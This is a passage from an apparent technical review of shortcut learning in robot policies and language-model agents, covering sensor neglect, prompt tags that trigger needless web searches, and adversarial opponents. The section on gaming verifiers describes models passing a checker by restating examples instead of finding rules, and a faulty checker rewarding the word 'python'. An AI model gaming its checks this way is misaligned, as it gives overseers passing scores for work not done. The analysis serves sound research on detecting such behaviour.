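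Even for the clock, the Sonic experiment does not isolate the effect of the agent's routine, because the new levels also changed the layout. A cleaner test would hold a trained agent still for a few seconds at the start of a familiar level. The layout would be the same, but the clock would be ahead of the agent's usual progress, so an agent that relied on the clock would jump too early.

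## Robots that rely on one sensor and neglect another

A robot's joint positions can serve the same purpose as the clock in Sonic. If the robot always makes the same movement, its joint positions indicate how far through the movement it is and what comes next. The robot may then neglect its camera, although only the camera can show that an object has moved.

Most of the recent evidence that robots rely on one sensor and neglect another comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded demonstrations and receives no reward. The main reinforcement learning experiment is older.

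### Sensor Dropout in a driving simulator

In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) trained policies to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with no other cars on the track. The policies had three sensor inputs: ten readings of the car's own state, such as its speed and its position on the track; distances in 19 directions from a laser scanner; and images from a front camera. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and NAF, which learn from stored experience and can output continuous steering and acceleration.

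Their method, Sensor Dropout, hides whole sensors at random during training. Three sensors have seven combinations that leave at least one working, and each combination was equally likely at first. Hiding a sensor also shrinks the total input to the network's shared layers, so the method multiplies the remaining values by

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i \delta_i K_i}$$

where K<sub>i</sub> is the number of values from sensor i, and δ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the sensor is working and 0 if not.

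The policy now has to drive with any of the seven combinations, and it may steer differently with each, so the car could jerk when a sensor cuts out. Liu and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss that penalizes disagreement:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \sum_i \big(\mu_c(s_i) - \tilde{\mu}_{c^*}(s_i)\big)^2$$

Here μ<sub>c</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>) is the action the policy chooses in situation s<sub>i</sub> with sensor combination c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The critic assigns the highest value to the actions chosen with combination c*, and the policy is trained to match those actions with the other combinations. With DDPG, Sensor Dropout alone reduced the variance in acceleration between combinations from 0.571 to 0.043, and adding the auxiliary loss reduced it to 0.014.

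Policies trained without Sensor Dropout lost much of their performance when the camera failed. Ordinary dropout, which hides individual numbers instead of whole sensors, did not prevent this loss. Policies trained with Sensor Dropout could still drive when both the camera and the laser were blocked. Liu and colleagues give the scores only in charts.

Their test may exaggerate the difference. The camera supplied 87.9% of the values entering the shared layers, so by the formula above, hiding it multiplies the other values by about eight. Only the policies trained with Sensor Dropout were trained on values that large.

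In another test, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the sensors. The policy with Sensor Dropout lost 9.8% of its score, while a baseline lost 51.7%. The baseline consisted of three single-sensor policies and a controller that chose between them, so these figures do not show how much Sensor Dropout helps a policy that already combines all three sensors.

The experiment showed that a reinforcement learning policy can depend heavily on one sensor even when other sensors provide enough information to drive. Robotics researchers later tried randomly hiding inputs to much larger networks trained by imitation learning, with mixed results.

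### Joint readings that crowd out the camera

Proprioception is a robot's readings of its own joints and position. Earlier studies disagreed about whether adding it to camera images helps a robot arm. Lu, Xia and colleagues investigated this in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026), using imitation learning. The proprioceptive inputs were the gripper's position, its orientation and how far open it was. On eight simulated tasks, the average success rate was 72.6% with the camera alone but 62.8% with both inputs.

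Lu and colleagues tested when adding proprioception to camera input did harm. While a camera-only policy carried out an assembly task, they replaced its actions, for ten steps at a time, with those of the policy that had both inputs. The replacements made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but they noticeably lowered the success rate when the arm had to find its next target. Proprioception shows where the gripper is but not where the object is, and the objects started in a different place in each trial.

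Lu and colleagues explain the neglect of vision by the way the two inputs share a gradient. Each input has its own branch of the network, which produces features f<sub>s</sub> for proprioception and f<sub>v</sub> for vision. The next layer processes both with functions ψ<sub>s</sub> and ψ<sub>v</sub> and adds the results to predict an action:

$$\hat{a} = \big(\psi_s(f_s) + \psi_v(f_v)\big) W + b$$

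The loss L is the squared difference between the predicted action â and the demonstrator's action a. By the chain rule, the gradient for the vision branch's parameters ω<sub>v</sub> is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega_v} = \frac{\partial \lVert\hat{a}-a\rVert^2}{\partial \hat{a}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{a}}{\partial f_v} \cdot \frac{\partial f_v}{\partial \omega_v}$$

The first factor is proportional to the error of the whole policy. If the policy has already made this error small using proprioception, the vision branch receives little gradient, however useful the images are. This effect is closely related to gradient starvation.

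The equation does not determine which input reduces the error first, but Lu and colleagues argue that it is proprioception, because its signal is simpler. When the gripper closes, for example, only a few pixels change in the image, but one of the seven proprioceptive numbers changes directly.

Their remedy, Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), slows the learning of the proprioception branch. An algorithm divides each demonstration into stretches of steady movement, and a small network then estimates the probability ρ that the arm is changing from one movement to another. The proprioception branch's parameters ω<sub>s</sub> follow the update

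$$\omega_s \leftarrow \omega_s - \lambda(1-\rho)\,\eta\,\nabla_{\omega_s} L$$

where η is the learning rate and λ is usually 0.3. The vision branch learns at its normal rate. The adjustment applies only in the first half of training, because applying it for longer made the policies worse.

GAP raised the average success rate on the eight tasks to 80.7%. The average was 73.3% when proprioception was hidden at random instead. In 120 trials on real robots, the policies succeeded 76 times with the camera alone, 52 times with both inputs, and 99 times with both inputs and GAP.

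Lu and colleagues also tested the vision branch separately by freezing it and training a new output layer on its features alone. In the assembly task, the success rate was 61% with the branch from an ordinary policy and 74% with the branch from a GAP policy. When the objects were in places the demonstrations had not covered, the rates were 45% and 69%. The ordinary policy had therefore learned less from the images, which is stronger evidence of neglect than a low score.

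It is less clear why GAP works. The published procedure averages ρ over batches of 128 examples, so ρ probably varies little between updates, and much of the benefit might come simply from training the proprioception branch more slowly. But the method of finding the transitions did matter, because using a clustering method instead reduced success at threading a pin through a hole from 52% to 37%. Lu and colleagues also write that a small λ slows the branch's training too little, but in their formula a smaller λ slows it more.

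### Removing the joint readings

A simpler remedy is to remove proprioception altogether. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, tried this with imitation learning on real robots. In one task, a robot had to put a pen in a holder on a table. The table was 80 cm high in all 300 demonstrations, and the researchers then tested the policies at other heights:

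| Input to the policy | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and proprioception | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| The same, with the height reading corrected by hand | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| The same, with random noise in the height reading | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| Camera only | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Camera only, with a wider view | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

The test with the corrected reading is the most informative. Changing one number to match the height of the table, while leaving the camera images alone, took the policy from never succeeding to always succeeding. The failure therefore came from how the policy used that number, a problem that its success at 80 cm did not reveal.

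Removing proprioception raised the average success rate across the tasks from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% when objects moved horizontally. These gains also required cameras that showed everything relevant to the task and a policy that output movements relative to the gripper's current position. Policies that output absolute positions or joint angles had a 0% success rate in new places, even without proprioception.

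Collecting more varied demonstrations helped much less. Zhao and colleagues recorded demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm, and the policy with proprioception still succeeded in only 11.7% of trials at 72 and 90 cm. Both test heights were outside the demonstrated range, so a wider range might work.

After Zhao and colleagues removed proprioception, the policy failed every trial on a table 100 cm high when it used the overhead camera, but succeeded in every trial when it used only the cameras on the robot's wrists. The wrist cameras move with the gripper, so their view of the pen stays much the same at any table height. Removing one input can thus leave a policy dependent on another that fails under the same change. Zhao and colleagues also report that their camera-only policies may need more training when the background changes.

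Removing a sensor lowers performance when the other sensors do not provide enough information. In one task used by Lu and colleagues, the robot had to push an object to a fixed point behind a wall, where the camera could not see it. The camera-only policy succeeded in 63.2% of trials, the GAP policy in 73.6%, and a policy trained with proprioception hidden part of the time in 79.2%.

Relying on its own position can also affect which action a robot attempts. In *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, Jung and Park (2026) used imitation learning to train a two-armed humanoid to pick up an apple. From one starting pose, it repeatedly favored its right hand even when the apple was on its left. Jung and Park swapped the values of selected arm joints between two starting poses and found that two joints in the right arm were a cause of the preference. The swap changed both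 the joint readings and the camera's view of the arms, so it does not isolate the effect of proprioception. For one starting pose with a low success rate, adding demonstrations from nearby poses raised the rate from 30% to 75%.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction. It can neglect the instruction if the scene indicates which task to perform. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this in three models trained by imitation on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead picked up a coke, which was a different task from the collection.

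Xing and colleagues attribute this to the way such collections combine separate datasets from different laboratories. Each dataset has few tasks and camera positions and overlaps little with the others. The camera position therefore indicates which dataset a recording belongs to, which narrows down the possible instructions.

They measure the link between viewpoint and instruction by their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, as a fraction of the average uncertainty of the two. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoints or instructions in common, and with viewpoint and instruction independent within each, this fraction is

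$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and instructions within each dataset. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one instruction, C is 0 and the fraction is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the instruction. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions in each, C is 8 and the fraction falls to one third. The policy then has to read the instruction to choose among four tasks. But the viewpoint still rules out the other dataset's four, because the mutual information itself remains one bit. Only overlap between the datasets can reduce it.

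An imitation-learning experiment on a real robot supports the value of overlap. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π<sub>0</sub>, a large vision-language-action model, on demonstrations in which each of two objects appeared from its own viewpoint. When they tested it with the viewpoints swapped, it succeeded in 20% of trials and scored 0.6 for following the viewpoint, on a scale where 0 means no shortcut. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0. The first two objects still appeared from only one viewpoint each in training, so the added data did not have to break the link between object and viewpoint for every object.

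More variety can also make the problem worse. In a simulation where each task had its own viewpoint, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced success to zero when the viewpoints were swapped between tasks.

Training data is only one cause. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models by imitation on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. Two versions of π<sub>0</sub> almost always performed the task that matched the viewpoint, while a smaller model, SmolVLA, never did. The researchers attribute these differences partly to the pretrained vision-language network inside each model and partly to earlier training on robot actions. By blocking parts of the network's internal communication, they found that images pushed the early layers toward the wrong task in every model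 they examined. In some models, later layers used the instruction to correct this.

One remedy, task scrubbing, adds a classifier trained to identify the task from the image features. Training reverses the classifier's gradient before it reaches the vision network, so the vision network learns features that make the task harder to identify. This makes the instruction a more reliable guide to the task than the image.

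| Model | Followed the viewpoint | Success, exchanged viewpoints | Success, original viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Each cell gives the rate before and after task scrubbing. Before scrubbing, SmolVLA failed most trials with exchanged viewpoints but never followed the viewpoint, so a low success rate alone would not have been enough to identify a shortcut. For π<sub>0.5</sub>, the policy from one of three training runs still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time after scrubbing.

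On a real two-armed robot, task scrubbing raised SmolVLA-V1's success rate from 0% to 100% when the scene contradicted the instruction. This result comes from one training run per condition. Gerigk and colleagues chose the method's strength partly by its success on mismatched scenes, which requires knowing beforehand which cue is misleading. All their experiments used two tasks, and the method needs a label for each task.

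### Hiding the dominant sensor

Sensor Dropout randomly chooses which sensors to hide. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) instead hide the one that the policy seems to use most. They trained a two-armed robot by imitation. Its inputs were camera images, written instructions and its motor currents, which indicate contact with objects.

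The method estimates dependence from attention, the weights by which a network combines its inputs. If p<sub>m</sub> is the share of attention on input m, the method finds the input with the largest share and hides it in up to 60% of the examples in the next training step. The hiding begins gradually and stops before training ends. The loss also contains a term that favors an even distribution of attention:

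$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

Shikada and colleagues tested six tasks, such as folding a towel and pulling out a plug, with five trials each. An ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials when the cameras worked, but in 2 of 30 when all the cameras cut out at random for 10% of the policy's decisions. The policy trained with targeted dropout succeeded in 15 of 30 trials under each condition. With working cameras, however, it failed all five attempts to close a zipper, while the ordinary policy succeeded in three.

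Random dropout did badly even with working cameras, succeeding in 4 of 30 trials. This differs sharply from the driving experiment, but the sensors were also less interchangeable. The car's own state was enough to drive with, whereas neither an instruction nor a motor current shows where a towel is. Random dropout hid the cameras in only 33% of steps, compared with 51% for targeted dropout, so hiding them too often cannot explain the result. Random dropout hid the instruction far more often, in 33% of steps compared with 5%.

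The comparison also changed two things at once, because random dropout did not include the attention term. That term had balanced attention across the three inputs before any sensor was hidden, so the benefit may not come from choosing the right sensor to hide.

Attention is also an imperfect measure of dependence. Gerigk and colleagues penalized attention to images directly. They then compared how strongly the instruction and the scene affected the network's representation of the action. By this measure, the instruction's influence rose above 90%, but π<sub>0</sub> still followed the viewpoint in 68% of mismatched trials.

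### Copying and trial and error

The shared-gradient explanation should also apply to reinforcement learning, because a policy trained on reward also passes one learning signal back through all its input branches. The driving experiment is consistent with this, although Liu and colleagues did not measure gradients during training.

Imitation learning may also favor proprioception because a demonstrator's next action usually continues the current movement, so the robot's own position predicts it well. Suppose a demonstration lasts 200 steps and the robot needs its camera in only 10 of them. A policy that copies the other 190 perfectly but gets those 10 wrong has an error rate of 5%. Its training loss may be low, but it could miss the object every time. In reinforcement learning, it would receive no reward for those attempts.

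Learning by trial and error can therefore reveal a failure that a robot would never encounter by copying, but only if the training situations vary. A robot that always practiced at an 80 cm table could earn the full reward while relying on its height reading.

Reward can reinforce a habit even when situations vary. A robot that keeps reaching for the same place will sometimes find the object there, and each success makes the movement more likely. Once it rarely tries other places, it has few successes there to learn from.

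Lu and colleagues took policies trained by imitation and trained them further on the robot's own experience, newly collected in simulation. Policies with both inputs still did worse than camera-only policies, at 78% compared with 88% in the assembly task and 50% compared with 71% in moving a cube between bins. With GAP, the rates were 94% and 82%. Practice did not remove the neglect of vision in this experiment, but Lu and colleagues do not describe a reward, so it is not a clear test of reinforcement learning. A better test would train the same network from scratch on the same tasks, once from demonstrations and once from reward, and then correct or falsify one joint reading at a time.

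## Language-model agents: a prompt tag decides which tool is called

The robots that ignored their instructions had learned by imitation, but *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related dependence in a language-model agent that learned from reward. The researchers created the misleading feature by adding a short tag to some prompts, so they could remove the tag and count how often the agent's decisions changed.

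### Two kinds of question and a tag

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. It could search the web or run Python code by writing a command in its answer, and the result was added to the text it was working from. The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection, for which Python is useful. A second language model judged the final answers, and the agent received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing for the tool calls themselves.

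In each run, Yang and colleagues added the same tag to every factual question and left the mathematics problems unchanged. They used three tags: a line giving the source as a web index, the word REFERENCE, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these shows whether a search is necessary, and the agent does not need them, because the wording of a question already shows whether it is about facts or mathematics.

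To test the agent, they used counterfactual pairs. Each pair was the same mathematics problem with and without the tag, and the measure is the difference in how often the agent searched:

$$\Delta_{\text{search}} = \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid x, \text{tag}) - \hat{\pi}(\text{search} \mid x)$$

Here x is the problem and π̂ is the observed rate of searching. The measure is a net change, so it can understate how many decisions depend on the tag. If the tag caused searches on some problems and prevented them on others, the two effects would cancel.

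### How GRPO credits a search

Yang and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO, the group-based method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, using groups of eight answers to each prompt. If answer i earns reward r<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *FIPO* (2026) notes that each step therefore gets equal credit, regardless of how much it contributed to the result.

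Suppose that four of the eight answers to a factual question include a search and three of those are right, while only one of the other four is right. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the answers with a search and −2 for those without. The update makes searching more likely after this prompt, whether the network responds to the question or to the tag.

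On a problem where searching doesn't affect the result, the advantages of the answers with a search cancel out on average, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages needless searches.

### Searching the web for arithmetic

The agents learned to search when they saw the tag, even on mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues tested them on new DeepMath problems and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems not used in training.

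| Tag used in training | Test problems | Searches, with and without tag | Accuracy, with and without tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% / 2.7% | 53.4% / 54.0% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% / 1.7% | 48.8% / 57.4% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |
| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 9.5% / 1.8% | 56.4% / 57.8% |
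| REFERENCE | GSM8K | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |

The web-index tag raised searches by 19.9 percentage points on DeepMath and 39.2 on GSM8K. In an agent trained on the same questions without tags, it changed searches by only −0.3 and +1.4 points. The dependence therefore came from training with the tag, although the meaning of the tag's words may have made it easier to learn.

The tag strongly influenced which tool the agent called, but the question usually still determined the choice. Even in the most extreme case, the agent made no search on about 60% of the tagged problems, so this was not single-feature reliance in the strict sense.

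In all six of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, accuracy was lower with the tag. With the answer-format tag, it was 11.8 points lower on GSM8K and 8.6 lower on DeepMath. But they say a needless search does not always harm the answer, since the agent can ignore what it finds, so checking only final answers might miss the dependence.

The extra searches do not explain these losses well. On GSM8K, the web-index tag caused by far the most extra searches but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The answer-format tag lowered accuracy by 11.8 points while increasing searches by only 9.5 points, so the extra searches could not account for the whole loss even if each one had made an answer wrong. Unlike the other tags, the answer-format tag also contains an instruction on how to write the answer, and training may have changed how the agent follows it. On DeepMath, training with tags does not account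 for the whole loss, because the agent trained without tags also scored 5.2 points lower when given the instruction.

### When the tag is sometimes wrong

In these runs, every tagged training question was factual. Yang and colleagues also trained agents with the answer-format tag on a mixture of both kinds of question, and varied the share of tagged questions that were factual:

| Tagged questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
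|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

They describe this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 80%. The exceptions probably have this effect because they add tagged mathematics problems to the training set. The agent can solve those problems without searching, so the updates reinforce answering a tagged prompt without a search.

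The language-model agents needed far more exceptions than the CoinRun agents, for which moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough. This could be because a CoinRun agent loses its reward if it runs past the coin, whereas a needless search may reduce the reward only slightly or not at all.

The threshold's exact position is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run. At 50%, the tag carries no information about the kind of question, so the 2.1-point effect on DeepMath gives a rough idea of the noise. The sharp drop appears in both columns, but both describe the same trained agents, so this is weaker confirmation than it seems.

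### Does a shortcut require skill with the tool?

Yang and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They tagged the mathematics problems with text that suggests code, such as the first line of a Python script or the header of a notebook cell, and checked whether these tags led the agent to run Python on factual questions. The tags mostly did not. The agent may not have learned to use Python well, or these tags may have been too weak, so the researchers also swapped the tags between the two kinds of question.

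| | Tags on factual questions: extra searches on mathematics | Tags on mathematics problems: extra Python calls on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tags that suggest searching | +7.7 to +39.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| Tags that suggest code | 0.0 to +3.5 points | −0.3 to +5.2 points |

The script-line tag accounts for the 5.2 points in the last cell, but it also raised Python calls by 4.1 points in an agent trained without it. The 5.2 points are therefore not good evidence of a learned shortcut.

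During training, the agent's accuracy rose by about 30 points on factual questions but did not improve on mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use reliably, and that it is much stronger when the tag's meaning matches the tool. They suggest that agents may become more prone to these shortcuts as they get better at using tools.

The results with swapped tags support the second part of this conclusion. With factual questions and the search tool held constant, tags that suggest searching had a much larger effect than tags that suggest code. The evidence for the first part is weaker because the experiment never varied the agent's skill independently of the task. The two columns of the table differ in the tool, the training questions and the test questions, as well as in how much the agent learned.

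Another explanation is that searching increased the agent's reward and running Python did not. Before training, the agent answered about 25% of the factual questions and 58% of the DeepMath problems correctly, so it had more to gain from searching. If running Python rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, GRPO would have reinforced it little after any tag, however skilled the agent was. The published tables do not show how often the agent used Python on mathematics, so they can't separate these explanations. Testing the same agent at several points in training would help separate them, as would starting with an agent that already uses Python well.

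Each condition also had only one training run of 30 updates, with 64 prompts per update, so the agent saw each question about twice. The largest effects are too big to attribute to variation among test questions, but a run with a different random seed could produce different numbers.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against a general link between capability and susceptibility. The researchers added wrong hints to prompts, such as "I think the answer is w". On addition problems, the hint lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 from 99.8% to 82.6%, but it lowered that of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, only from 99.6% to 97.8%. The two models are very different, and the hint had no significant effect on GPT-4 in the five other tasks. But Fu and colleagues also report that models' dependence on such spurious features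 fell during training. The two studies are compatible if susceptibility depends on whether the feature predicts reward in training. The tag appeared with questions where searching led to reward, whereas following a wrong hint earns no reward.

### A penalty for needless calls

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues changed the reward. A language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was necessary, and every needless call cost the agent 0.5:

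$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,n$$

where r<sub>task</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of calls judged needless. A correct answer with two needless calls therefore earns no more than a wrong answer with none.

After this training, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without the tag. Accuracy on mathematics stayed about the same or improved. With the web-index tag, for example, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

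The agent may still depend on the tag even if its search rate is near zero under both conditions. The penalty may have made it reluctant to search, and an agent that never searched would get the same result. The published results with the penalty cover only mathematics, where searching is useless, so they do not show whether the agent still searched on factual questions or whether the tag still influenced it there.

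The penalty's design makes this a real possibility. In training, the tag appeared only on factual questions, so the agent never received a penalty for searching on a tagged mathematics problem. The penalty could apply only to the agent's few searches on untagged mathematics problems and to factual searches that the judge considered unnecessary. The judge was told to call a search necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, and such a model might know many of the factual answers from memory.

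A search that raised the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points would be worth making only if the judge rejected fewer than 60% of such searches, since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A missing test would compare how often the agent searches on factual questions with and without the tag. An agent that had learned to judge the question would search equally often in both cases, at a rate well above zero.

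### Shortcuts that exploit the answer checker

In this experiment, a correct answer earned the reward and the misleading feature was in the prompt. Other work on language models uses "shortcut" to mean an answer that earns an undeserved reward, usually in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. In a simple example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The task is to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A checker that tests only whether the output gives every train the right direction will also accept "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which only repeats the examples.

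Helff and colleagues detect this by checking the model's finished output a second time, on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. A real rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

Each model received 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 according to the detailed table). It also properly solved 44% of the hardest puzzles at high effort, compared with 8% at low effort, so the additional reasoning produced more real rules as well as more shortcuts. The smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368 shortcuts, nearly three quarters of all those in the study, while the full GPT-5 produced 4.

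Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models without RLVR and describe the behavior as specific to models trained with it. However, they had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models, whose training is public, had RLVR but produced no shortcuts. A training experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model were trained on these puzzles, one with the ordinary checker and one with the checker that renames the trains. After about 250 steps, the first model's reward from the ordinary checker kept rising while its score on the renamed puzzles leveled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10, while the second model's gap stayed near zero.

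A model that copies the examples is not relying on an input feature. The test with new names changes what the checker uses but leaves the prompt the same. If the new names appeared in the prompt, the model could list those instead and still pass the ordinary check. Changing a single input feature doesn't make this strategy fail, so the remedy is a better checker. In the tool-use experiment, by contrast, the answer could be correct and deserve its reward even though the agent chose its tool for the wrong reason.

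The same distinction applies to trigger words, which can appear in the prompt or in the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a faulty checker also rewarded wrong answers if they contained "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker had no fault. The model could write this word in any answer, whereas someone else decides whether a tag appears in the prompt. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The tag's effect similarly disappeared at weaker correlations, although the causes may differ.

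The scoring model can also learn a shortcut. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, discuss scoring models trained on human preferences. If people usually preferred the longer answer in the training data, the scoring model may reward length itself, which is a misleading feature, and the policy then learns to write long answers.

### Memorized answers and random rewards

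Some models improve even when the reward is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model, scored much higher on standard tests after training with random or deliberately wrong rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced this result on the MATH-500 test, but the same training barely improved a Llama model or made it worse.

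Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that training with wrong rewards makes Qwen2.5-Math retrieve answers it had memorized, because the test questions were in its pretraining data. As this training went on, the answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to the model, while the full text, including the questions, became less predictable. This did not happen on a newer test whose questions had probably not leaked.

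Yan and colleagues also looked for the part of the network responsible for the gain, using questions that the model had answered wrongly before the training and correctly after it. When they restored the original weights in parts of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on the selected MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, but the change made no difference on the newer test. The original model scored 78% on the same MATH-500 questions, so this removed more than half of the gain. That baseline is surprisingly high for questions chosen because the original model had failed them. The researchers limit their claim about this mechanism to the Qwen2.5 family.

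Memorization is probably not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards could also improve an OLMo model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. They took two versions of the model from slightly different points in its original training and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. After training on one set of answers, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. They conclude that random updates can bring out abilities a model already has but seldom uses. According to Mao and colleagues, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, that a stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. This cannot explain the difference between the two OLMo versions, since both learned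 from the same answers.

Whichever account is right, random rewards do not teach a policy to rely on one input feature the way the agent relies on the tag. A random reward is equally likely after any prompt and any answer, so no feature can predict it. A model that retrieves memorized answers also has to recognize the question, usually from many of its words together. It would fail on questions it has never seen, whereas a few added words can make the agent with the tag fail on a problem it would otherwise solve.

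## Features that an opponent can control

Anyone who can write part of a prompt can add a tag that changes which tool an agent calls. An opponent in a game similarly controls every feature that describes its own position or behavior. A policy that copies such a feature can fail every time, as it does in the four-cue example when the strong cue is always wrong.

### Altering the observation or acting in the world

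An opponent can alter an observation directly, for example by changing pixels before they reach the network. It can also act in the world so that a sensor accurately records what it wants the policy to see. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that pedestrians and other drivers affect what a self-driving car's camera shows, but cannot change arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can place orders that appear in everyone's market data but cannot change other people's orders.

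Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) make the same argument about computer security in *Network Defense is Not a Game*. They trained agents to protect a simulated network of ten computers. Each agent received counts of events such as file transfers, failed requests and signs of scanning, and it could isolate a computer or move it to another network, including a decoy. To falsify these counts directly, an intruder would have to tamper with network traffic and logs, which encryption and other ordinary measures can prevent. But the intruder can change the counts just by behaving differently, and the logs will record that behavior correctly. The researchers therefore consider this indirect manipulation the more realistic threat.

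In the experiment, the intruder added only actions that a legitimate user might take, and the defender's performance fell sharply. The published learning curves come from an agent that trained against this deceptive intruder and failed to find a good policy. They show that the deception made the task harder, but not which counts the agent depended on.

### Losing to an opponent that barely plays

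Gleave and colleagues studied this dependence in two-player games between simulated robots. Each robot's policy received the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Other researchers had already trained the policies for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against earlier versions of each other.

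The main results come from three games between humanoid robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in Sumo Humans each wrestler tries to stay standing until the other has fallen. Gleave and colleagues fixed the policy of one player, the victim, and used PPO to train a new opponent to beat it. Training the opponent took less than 3% as many steps as training the victim.

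In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The new goalkeeper in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and it beat most of its victims more often than normal goalkeepers did.

In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls loses immediately, so the new opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling wrestler won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

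### The masking test

A body on the ground could simply be in the runner's way. To rule this out, Gleave and colleagues replaced the victim's readings of its opponent's position with fixed values from a typical starting position. They left the victim's network unchanged and used the same opponents as before. The table gives the share of games that the blocker won in You Shall Not Pass:

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker's position | Runner sees a fixed position |
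|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained against this runner | 86% | at most 1% |

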